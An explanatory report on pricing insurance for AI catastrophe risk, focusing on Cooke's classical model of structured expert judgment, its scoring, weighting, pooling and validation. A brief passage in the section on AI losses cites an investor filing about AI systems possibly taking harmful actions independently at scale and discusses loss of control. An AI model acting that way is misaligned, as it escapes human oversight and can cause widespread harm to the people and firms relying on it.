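# Structured expert judgment in place of claims data for pricing AI tail risk

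## How insurers set a price and what is missing for AI

An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses in exchange for a fee, the premium, which it normally calculates from records of past claims. Artificial intelligence has begun to produce ordinary claims, such as those over copyright or false statements, but insurers have no past claims from which to price an AI catastrophe. One proposed way to fill that gap is structured expert judgment, in which an analyst obtains probabilities from specialists under a fixed, documented protocol and combines them by a stated rule. Whether this can support a premium depends on what goes into a premium and which part is missing for AI.

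### What goes into a premium

Most of the calculation rests on two quantities. Frequency is the number of claims an average policy produces in a year, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Their product is the expected loss, the probability-weighted average of what the insurer would pay in a year. The insurer then adds its expenses (staff, commissions, the cost of handling claims) and a risk load, which is the charge for bearing uncertainty:

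premium = (frequency × severity) + expenses + risk load

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops against fire. One shop in a hundred has a fire in a given year, and a fire costs $50,000. The expected loss per shop is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500. With $200 for expenses and a risk load of $50, the premium is $750. The insurer can check the price afterwards with the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned. Here it should be about 67%, and if it stays well above that for several years, the premium is too low.

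The insurer can trust the price because there are many fires and they are mostly unrelated. It expects 100 fires a year, and if fires at different shops are independent, the count will fall between about 80 and 120 in 95 years out of 100. One year of records is thus enough to estimate the frequency to within about 20%, and five years to within about 9%. With only 100 shops, the insurer would expect one fire a year and would often see none or two, so one year's count would be a poor estimate of the frequency.

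Independence between losses matters as much as the number of policies. Suppose the same 10,000 shops never burn separately but have a 1% chance each year of all burning at once. The expected loss is still $500 per shop, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $500 million in the other, about 67 times its annual premium income of $7.5 million. Insurers call the risk of such very rare, very large losses tail risk.

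Insurers protect themselves from the largest claims with a policy limit, the most that a policy will pay. A limit also simplifies the arithmetic. If a catastrophe would cause far more damage than the limit covers, its exact cost no longer matters to the insurer, who pays the full limit either way. The expected loss from that catastrophe is then just its yearly probability times the limit. So for a single policy against disaster, the severity problem mostly goes away and nearly everything hangs on the probability. (It comes back when one event triggers many policies: 200 policies with limits of $50 million add up to $10 billion.)

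### Why a few years of records are not enough

Records cannot supply the probability of an AI loss large enough to use all of a policy's limit. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so insurers have about four years of experience with widely used generative AI. If no event in those four years was large enough to use all of a $50 million limit, the record is still too short to show how likely such an event is.

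| True chance of the event in a year | Chance of seeing no event in four years | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 66% | $5,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.96% | $5,000 |

Four years without a disaster are the most likely outcome in every row, yet the expected loss in the top row is a thousand times that in the bottom row. At 95% confidence, four such years rule out only a yearly probability above about 53%. An insurer would need roughly 3,000 years without a disaster to rule out a probability above 1 in 1,000. A disaster in the record would not help much either. If a 1-in-1,000-year event happened in the third year, the observed rate would be one in four, and an insurer who relied on it would overestimate the expected loss by a factor of 250.

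When an event strikes all of an insurer's customers together, four years contain only four observations, however many policies the insurer has sold. Thousands of customers provide thousands of customer-years of experience only for losses that strike them separately, such as shop fires. The loss ratio fails as a check for the same reason. An insurer charging a tenth of the right price would show a loss ratio of zero in almost every year and would look very profitable.

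### The AI losses at issue

Thousands of unrelated companies now use the same few general-purpose models for hiring, lending, medical work and customer service, so a defect in one model could reach every company using it at about the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that this dependence on shared models is the clearest new problem for insurers. Most of the other threats resemble risks that insurers already know. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company, but could not afford a provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses. A court ruling could also cause losses at many companies at once by making a common use of AI unlawful.

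People may also use AI to attack. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its planned share sale in October 2026 that listed malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure among the risks. It added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Insurers have some history for cyberattacks, since AI so far mainly strengthens familiar methods, but none for AI-assisted biological attacks. Attackers also adapt, so even a good record of past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones.

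Finally, an AI system might cause harm that nobody intended. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the same filing, raised the possibility that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." Specialists call the extreme form of this loss of control, and there may be no clear point at which it begins. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes AI agents, systems that plan and act through other software, as lying on a continuum of autonomy and delegated authority. An insurer would have to decide where on that continuum ordinary software error ends and loss of control begins.

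None of these events belongs to one branch of insurance. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* groups AI-driven losses into six families that cut across cyber, general liability, professional liability and the cover companies buy for their directors. CyberCube supplies risk models to insurers and has a commercial interest in new categories, but the overlap is real, since a single model failure could lead to a malpractice claim at a hospital and a discrimination claim at a bank.

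Most AI losses on record did not come from a shared model failing everywhere at once, so the records contain almost no information about how often that will happen. RAND, an American research institute, examined a database of 249 lawsuits over generative AI and found that 60% concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. In a separate database of 713 public incidents, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people). An insurer could use such records to begin pricing copyright claims or fraud.

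Even the ordinary losses are hard to average. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists losses from false AI-generated content and related failures. They range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. The two cases are only loosely comparable, since the settlement concerned pirated books and not a chatbot's mistakes. Still, an average over a range that wide would shift with every large case.

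### The market in late 2026

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, sorts insurers' responses to AI into three groups, based on the policy forms that insurers file with American state regulators. Some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group has taken no position, according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings*. An insurer may respond differently in different branches of its business.

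The exclusions have drawn the most attention. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, by CSIS's count, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. Some of the wording is very broad. For example, the insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove the cover.

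The filings alone do not prove the retreat that CSIS sees in them, because an insurer may never use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so. RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO wording, and Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication, reported in July that the extent of use would remain unclear until policies came up for renewal. It is clearer that exclusions are spreading. In mid-November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them spreading through general liability and professional liability policies.

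Insurers call a policy silent if it does not mention AI. A customer with such a policy may reasonably expect it to pay for an AI-related loss, and a court may agree. The insurer would then be covering a risk it never charged for. RAND identified the insurers with silent policies by elimination, counting those that had neither excluded nor covered AI, so the group's exact size is uncertain. Its finding is consistent with a February 2026 statement by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks."

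A small market sells insurance written specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, mainly against drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions move away from its training data. Armilla launched a liability product with backing from the Lloyd's market in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company followed in July. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. RAND found no stand-alone AI policies in the admitted market, the part of American insurance in which state regulators review insurers' forms; specialist insurers often sell outside it. Coverage limits top out at about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public materials named it, but they caution that the contract may be narrower.

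Demand for AI cover does not seem to be the obstacle. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association, surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though survey answers may overstate what firms would actually pay. Firms that had already suffered serious AI failures were among the most interested. If the riskiest firms are the most likely to buy, a premium set for the average firm will be too low. The report names three features of generative AI that make it hard to meet the industry's standard test of insurability: very large possible losses, large average losses, and insurers' difficulty in seeing how customers use the technology.

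The gap is widest for the companies that build the leading models. OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount, and the company agreed to pay it from its own funds. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It also warned that the cost of a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, and Anthropic attached neither a probability nor a sum to this one, but the warning is consistent with the limits insurers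 now offer. For now, any premium for AI catastrophe will cover only the first tens or hundreds of millions of dollars of damage, and the rest will fall on the company, its victims or the state.

### Expert judgment in place of claims

CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing figures on frequency and severity. That could work within a few years for common failures, but for an event expected once in a thousand years it would leave the insurer in roughly the position shown in the table above. Insurers already rely on opinion. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it noted that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Structured expert judgment would make that reliance explicit and open to checking. An analyst might ask a panel for the probability that a fault in one AI model will cause insured losses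 above $1 billion within twelve months, and would record each expert's answer and reasons. The best-known version is the classical model of the mathematician Roger Cooke, in which the analyst also tests the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and gives more weight to those who do well. Analysts have used such methods for volcanoes, dams and nuclear reactors, where the worst events are also too rare to count. The combined probability would replace the missing frequency in the premium formula. The insurer would still have to account for uncertainty about that probability, which actuaries call parameter uncertainty, in the price, most directly through the risk load.

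## How the classical model scores and weights experts

The classical model grew out of nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents that included its experts' raw estimates. The estimates differed so much that analysts had to ask whose to believe and how to combine them, as Cooke recalls in the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021). Later studies weighted every expert equally. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the idea of weighting experts by their test results to a 1988 paper by Cooke, Mendel and Thijs. Cooke set out the full procedure in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* and named it after classical hypothesis testing, on which its scoring is based. It has barely changed since then, and Cooke mentions only a new formula for one of the two scores, which he calls cosmetic.

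The experts and the client agree on a method before anyone has seen the result, though the experts need not agree with each other. Cooke and Goossens (2008) call this rational consensus in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. Anyone who later rejects the result has to show what was wrong with the method. Outsiders must be able to check the data and the calculations, and the analyst may not count one expert's opinion for more than another's before testing them.

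### Choosing the experts

The analyst first lists as many people who know the field as possible. A committee then picks a panel based on reputation, experimental experience, publications and familiarity with probability, according to the summary *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement*. Panels usually have about ten members. For a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, researchers found nine experts by searching the scientific literature and asking senior colleagues for names.

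Reputation helps an expert get onto the panel but does not affect the weights. Having experts rate each other would take much less work than testing them. However, Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which these ratings matched experience and publication records but not performance.

### Writing the questions

Expert judgment suits only quantities that people could observe in principle but cannot measure in practice, such as the toxicity of a new chemical to humans. A panel is unnecessary for a quantity that has already been measured, such as the speed of light, and useless where there is no relevant science. The wording of the questions also matters. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, distinguish uncertainty, which an observation would remove, from ambiguity, which only clearer language can remove. Much of an analyst's work goes into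 removing ambiguity.

The standard version of the method also needs answers on a continuous scale, such as a cost or a percentage. Cooke's book includes a version for events that either happen or do not, but *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions. An AI catastrophe either happens or does not, so an insurer would probably have to reword the target question to ask for a quantity.

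Seed questions should come from the same field as the target questions and take the same form. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people, and their scores on them do not predict their scores in their own field. The best seed questions concern results that will come out shortly after the interviews, so that no expert can already know them. For example, if the target is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030, an analyst who interviews experts in November could ask for the figures for recent years that an official report will publish in December. If the field has no suitable data, the analyst can use data from a neighboring field. For a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, analysts asked about other pairings of parasite and oyster.

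Seed questions can be badly chosen. An early study of space debris used seed questions about how many pieces had entered orbit in past years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count these seed questions as a failure because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply. They advise analysts who cannot find good seed questions to settle for a more modest goal, such as a survey of opinion in the field.

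Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, provided there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts can spare a day or more. One or two specialists from outside the panel should try out all the questions first.

### Eliciting the 5%, 50% and 95% points

The analyst usually trains the experts together, with about five practice questions, and then interviews each of them alone. For each seed and target question, the expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. If the question is what percentage of companies will report an AI-related security incident next year, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 believes there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 30% and 70%.

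Experts often say they do not know the answer. Cooke and Goossens suggest replying that nobody does, and that an expert who is very unsure should give a very wide range. Interviews should last no more than half a day, because people tire after about two hours. Most studies have taken one to three months of work in total.

Very small quantities are a problem because the three numbers must differ and cannot sit at the physical limit of the scale, yet an expert asked about a tiny percentage may give 0% as her 5% point. If more training does not help, the analyst adds a minute amount, such as 0.00000001. This makes no difference on an ordinary scale, but the size of that arbitrary amount could affect the result on a logarithmic scale, which analysts use for quantities that range over many powers of ten.

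### The calibration score

The expert's three numbers divide the scale into four bins. If her probabilities are right, the true answers should fall below her 5% point 5% of the time, between her 5% and 50% points 45% of the time, between her 50% and 95% points another 45% of the time, and above her 95% point 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit these. The analyst begins by calculating a statistic, T:

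T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of seed questions, p₁ to p₄ are the stated bin probabilities (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell in each bin, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum in brackets is the relative information of the observed shares with respect to the stated probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they match. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

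If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because any three of the shares determine the fourth.) The score is then:

calibration score = 1 − F(T)

F(T) is the probability that a variable with that distribution is no larger than T. The calibration score is therefore a p-value, the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would miss by at least this much through bad luck. Take three experts who have each answered 20 seed questions:

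| Expert | True answers in each bin | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

Multiplying Expert B's shares by N turns them into counts, so T = 2 × [2 ln(2/1) + 8 ln(8/9) + 8 ln(8/9) + 2 ln(2/1)] ≈ 1.78. Expert C is overconfident, because her 90% ranges missed 10 of the 20 answers when they should have missed about two.

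Scores like C's are common. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 with 322 experts in total, all established specialists in their fields. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

Differences near the top of the scale mean much less. With many independent questions, an expert whose probabilities are exactly right is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, so her score averages about 0.5. With only ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because the counts cannot match the expected 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. In a ten-question example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give identical estimates except for four of their 50% points. The expert whose 50% points are exactly right on those four questions scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because a true value equal to the 50% point counts as falling in the bin below it. Hanea and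 Nane consider both experts well calibrated. Calleo (2026) shows in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that seed questions with a common cause distort the score further.

### The information score

The calibration score penalizes overly wide ranges only slightly. An expert whose ranges contain all 20 answers, with ten on each side of her 50% points, still gets a calibration score of 0.24. The classical model therefore also includes an information score, which measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a flat background distribution.

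The analyst first needs a range for the background. For each question, this starts at the lowest number that any expert gave and ends at the highest, stretched if necessary to include the true answer. The analyst then extends it by 10% of its length at each end, so a range from 20 to 70 becomes 15 to 75. For percentages, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. The score for one question is:

information score = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

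Here r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the background range that the expert's four bins cover, which are also the probabilities a flat distribution would give them. The analyst averages the result over all the seed questions.

Suppose that every seed question concerns a percentage and that Expert A always answers 30, 50 and 70. Her bins take up 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range from 0 to 100, and her information score is 0.55. If Expert B answers 40, 50 and 60, his score is 1.15. If Expert C answers 47.5, 50 and 52.5, hers is 2.38. C's 90% range is only an eighth as wide as A's, yet her information score is just over four times as high. (Real experts would vary their answers from question to question, but the arithmetic is the same.)

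Hanea and Nane advise using a background measure that is flat on a logarithmic scale when answers to a question span more than about four powers of ten, as estimates of a rare disaster easily might. No theory settles this choice for the analyst, who should therefore check whether it affects the result.

### From scores to weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off, α:

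weight before scaling = calibration score × information score, if calibration score ≥ α; otherwise 0

Dividing each result by the total makes the weights add up to 100%. For the three experts above, the results are as follows:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 43.7% | 43.7% |
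| B | 0.62 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| C | 0.00014 | 2.38 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 0% |

Expert A is better calibrated than Expert B, but B gets more weight because both are well calibrated and B's ranges are half as wide. Expert C has almost no influence even without a cut-off. To match A's weight, she would need an information score of about 4,000, and no expert in the older studies that Hanea and Nane examined scored above 3.81.

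Calibration dominates the weights because it varies far more than information. Within a typical study, information scores differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several powers of ten. Halving the width of a range adds only about 0.6 to the information score. For a given pattern of misses, T grows in proportion to the number of questions, and the calibration score falls roughly exponentially as T rises. If Expert C answered 40 questions with the same pattern of misses, her calibration score would fall from 0.00014 to about 0.000000007. Cooke intended this, so that experts could not make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

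The analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, pools the experts who pass, and treats the pooled distribution as another expert. The pooled distribution has its own 5%, 50% and 95% points for every seed question, so it gets its own calibration and information scores. The analyst keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of those two scores. In the example, the three possible cut-offs keep all three experts, A and B, or A alone. In the Great Lakes study, which had 13 seed questions, the nine experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. The best cut-off kept two experts, and their pooled distribution scored 0.93, well above either expert's own score.

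In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, only one expert was left with any weight, and an insurer might hesitate to base a price on one person's numbers. Cooke and Goossens reply that the other experts' knowledge is already present in the result and that adding their answers would only add noise. Experts with zero weight do still affect the background range, so removing them from the study can change everyone else's scores. The reply is convincing when the losing experts score like Expert C. It is weaker when the gap could be due to chance, like that between 0.83 and 0.39, because the weights depend on the exact scores and not just on who passed. The next section examines the evidence on whether performance weights do better than equal weights on new questions.

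An analyst could instead choose the weights that give the pooled distribution the best score. Cooke and Goossens tried this and found that the weights often had little to do with the experts' performance. In a Dutch study of office rents, for example, the pool would have scored higher if it had left out a portfolio manager with a calibration score of 0.15 and kept one who scored 0.02. Experts would have little reason to accept such weights, or to answer carefully if their influence seemed haphazard.

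In a variant called item weights, the analyst recalculates the information part of each expert's weight for every question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question has less influence on that question alone. This works only if experts know where their knowledge is weak, and anecdotal evidence suggests that they judge this better after more training.

### Why misreporting does not pay in the long run

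Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that with enough seed questions, an expert who tries to gain influence by giving narrower ranges than she believes in lowers her expected weight. If she reports what she believes, she expects the true answers to fall in her bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. T then follows the chi-square distribution, and she can expect a calibration score of about 0.5 however many questions there are. If she narrows her ranges, she expects some other pattern, such as 25% in each bin. The relative information between that pattern and the stated one is a fixed number above zero. Since T is 2N times that number, it grows without limit as questions are added, and her expected calibration score falls toward zero. Narrower ranges raise her information score only by a limited factor, which is too little to offset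 this fall. The proof also needs the cut-off, which is why the weights have one.

This guarantee is weaker in practice. It holds for large numbers of questions, and a study with 10 or 20 may not have enough. Calleo notes that critics have objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honest answers always give the best expected score. The proof also covers only the expert's weight, so an expert who recognizes the seed questions could answer them honestly, earn a high weight and then slant her answer to the target question. Seed questions about unpublished results are harder to recognize. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke accepts that experts could game the system in theory but thinks this would be easy to spot. In all his applications, he and his colleagues suspected only one expert of letting business interests shape the answers. A panel on AI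 catastrophe would probably include more people with a stake in the result.

### Why the pool is arithmetic

The last step is to combine the experts' distributions for each target question. The analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a full distribution by spreading the stated probability evenly within each bin, and then takes the weighted arithmetic average, known as the linear pool:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₑfₑ(x)

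Here f₁ to fₑ are the distributions of experts 1 to e, and w₁ to wₑ are their weights. If Experts A and B answer a target question as they did the seed questions, the pooled 90% range runs from about 31 to 69. That is nearly as wide as A's range, although B has the larger weight, because averaging the distributions keeps most of the extreme values that either expert considers possible.

The main alternative to the linear pool is the geometric pool, in which the analyst raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales them to add up to 100%. Cooke prefers the linear pool because it has the marginalization property, which means that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same answer. Suppose two experts with equal weights both put the chance of no loss at 50%. One gives 40% to a moderate loss and 10% to a severe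 one, and the other gives 10% and 40%. The linear pool puts the chance of some loss at 50%, as both experts do. The geometric pool gives 50%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 90%, so after rescaling the chance of some loss is 44%. If the analyst had asked only about loss or no loss, the geometric pool would have given 50%. Insurers often split the same loss into several layers, so they would not want the overall probability to depend on the number of layers.

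Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, point out two further problems with geometric pooling. If any expert gives a value zero probability, the pooled distribution does too. If two experts' distributions barely overlap, most of the pooled probability can fall between them, on values that neither expert thinks likely.

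Analysts could also average the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% points directly. For A and B with equal weights, this would give a 90% range from 35 to 65. Cooke tried this method on the 33 studies from after 2006. The resulting ranges were too narrow, and the pooled calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 of the studies and below 0.001 in nine of those. The linear pool also has a drawback for tail risk, because one expert who thinks a disaster is a thousand times more likely than the others do can determine almost the whole average.

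## Whether performance weights beat a simple average

A simple average of the experts' distributions needs no seed questions. Performance weights are therefore worth the extra work only if they give better answers to new questions. Analysts seldom learn the answers to the target questions, so they usually compare the two methods on seed questions instead. The result depends a good deal on how they make the comparison.

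### Scoring on the same questions

Early evidence appeared to strongly favor performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) reports that they scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, and had the highest score of any method in 27. The score is the pool's calibration score times its information score. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports similar results for 33 later studies, where equal weights scored higher in only one and performance weights scored 3.4 times as high on average.

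In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that such comparisons favor performance weights because the analyst chooses the weights and scores the result on the same seed questions. An expert who was lucky on those ten questions gets a large weight, and the same luck then raises the pool's score. Clemen suggested leaving out one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and scoring the pool on the missing question. He tried this on 14 studies, and performance weights beat the simple average in nine. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce nine or more wins about 21% of the time.

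Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the test on more of the early studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the set to 40. Colson and Cooke note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those Cooke and Goossens published, so errors in the software may explain part of the disagreement.

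Cooke's main reply is that Clemen's test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts are equally wrong, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The pool then gives tails a 32% chance, and the analyst scores it on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the pool's probability of heads to 32%. Over the ten tosses, the probability that the pool assigns to the actual results is about 1/87 of what it would be with equal weights. The bias is real, but the example also shows how much one question can change the weights. Colson and Cooke found that in real studies, removing one question can change an expert's calibration score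 by a factor of three or more.

### Holding back a fifth of the questions

Colson and Cooke held back about 20% of the seed questions. For a study with ten questions, they calculated the weights from eight, scored both methods on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights had the higher average score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

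The advantage of performance weights was much smaller than before, at 1.4 times the score of equal weights instead of 3.4. Part of the drop arises because it is hard to distinguish a good pool from a poor one with only two questions. A pool gets a calibration score of 0.94 if one answer falls in each of its two middle bins, however wide those bins are. But Colson and Cooke accept that performance weights lose some calibration on new questions. The result also depends on calculating the weights from 80% of the questions. When they used only 20% to 40%, performance weights beat equal weights in 19 or 20 studies, which is not statistically significant. They have a good reason to prefer 80%, since weights from so few questions are unstable and do not resemble the weights in a real study.

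*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of them. The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the mean calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. The gain is useful for forecasting next year's number of AI incidents, but less so for a catastrophe insurer, whose losses lie beyond the range and who may not want to discard most of the panel's opinions about them.

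Performance weights help most when the panel includes at least one very good expert. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. The number of experts and seed questions mattered less. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes a similar pattern for panels of language models. A simple average was competitive when all the language models were strong, and the classical model's weights helped most when some were unreliable.

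Individual studies vary widely around the averages. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weights scored less than half as high as equal weights. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gave 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of those choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the choice. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the test supports the method but not any particular set of weights, and an insurer would have to price from a particular set.

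### Averaging distributions and averaging best guesses

Many people who consult experts average their best guesses and don't use distributions. On 570 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues treated each expert's median as a best guess and compared the average of these guesses with the medians of the pooled distributions. The error of the averaged guesses was typically 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. The researchers describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%, but pooling reduced the error by about 32% and 39%.

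In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their median estimates averaged 533, but the true number was 200. The medians of both pools were close to 200, because a few very high guesses can raise the average of the guesses much more than the median of a pool.

Most of the improvement came from pooling whole distributions, which does not require seed questions. Weighting by performance reduced the error by only about another 12%, and Clemen's objection applies to that reduction because the weights came from the same questions used to measure the error.

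### Whether experts really differ

Equal weights make most sense if differences in the experts' scores are mostly luck, because one expert was tired, say, or the questions happened to suit another. Cooke and colleagues call this the random expert hypothesis. They tested it by randomly shuffling the answers to each question among the experts on a panel, 1,000 times for each study. If the differences are luck, the real panel should look like one of the shuffled panels. If some experts are consistently better, shuffling mixes their good answers with other people's bad ones, and the average calibration score usually falls.

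In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of the scrambled panels. Chance alone would produce this result in two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that differences could still be due to chance in about a fifth of the panels.

They also argue that this result counts directly against equal weights, because anyone who thinks equal weights are at least as good must believe that the experts do not differ. This does not follow, because experts may differ even when ten questions are too few to show reliably who is better, and an average could then do as well as the weights. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. The scrambling test also covers only seed questions that the experts answered in the same study, so it cannot show that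 the best experts on those questions are also the best on the target questions.

### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

In the classical model, the experts usually answer alone and a formula combines their answers. Other protocols rely more on the experts learning from each other. In Delphi, they answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds, often until the answers converge. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator helps the group agree on one distribution. Discussion sometimes brings out facts that only one expert knows, but Dong and colleagues list the usual problems with group agreement: strong personalities dominate, some people hide their real views, and the group may become overconfident or more extreme. Delphi's anonymity reduces some of these problems. Neither Delphi nor SHELF depends on seed questions, so an insurer will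 often have no score for judging the result.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the questions and gives a private estimate. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses them with a facilitator, mainly to clear up different readings of the question and examine the evidence. Each expert then gives a second and final private estimate, which need not agree with the others, and the analyst combines these, usually with equal weights. For ranges, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and then say how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The analyst stretches or shrinks each range to 90% confidence. Asking for ranges this way reduces overconfidence compared with asking for a 90% range directly.

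In 2017, the Australian Department of Defence combined IDEA with the classical model to forecast losses of an aircraft it had never flown. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues measured what each step added. Experts answered the first round by email, so they could look up sources, and 11 of the 20 had done so or already knew a source for at least one seed question. That left nine experts and 14 seed questions.

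| Method | Answers inside the 90% ranges before discussion | Calibration × information before discussion | Calibration × information after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single expert | 36% (typical expert) | 0.10 (best expert) | Higher for eight of the nine |
| Equal weights | 93% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Performance weights | 93% | 0.55 to 0.71 | Lower by 0.03 to 0.22 |

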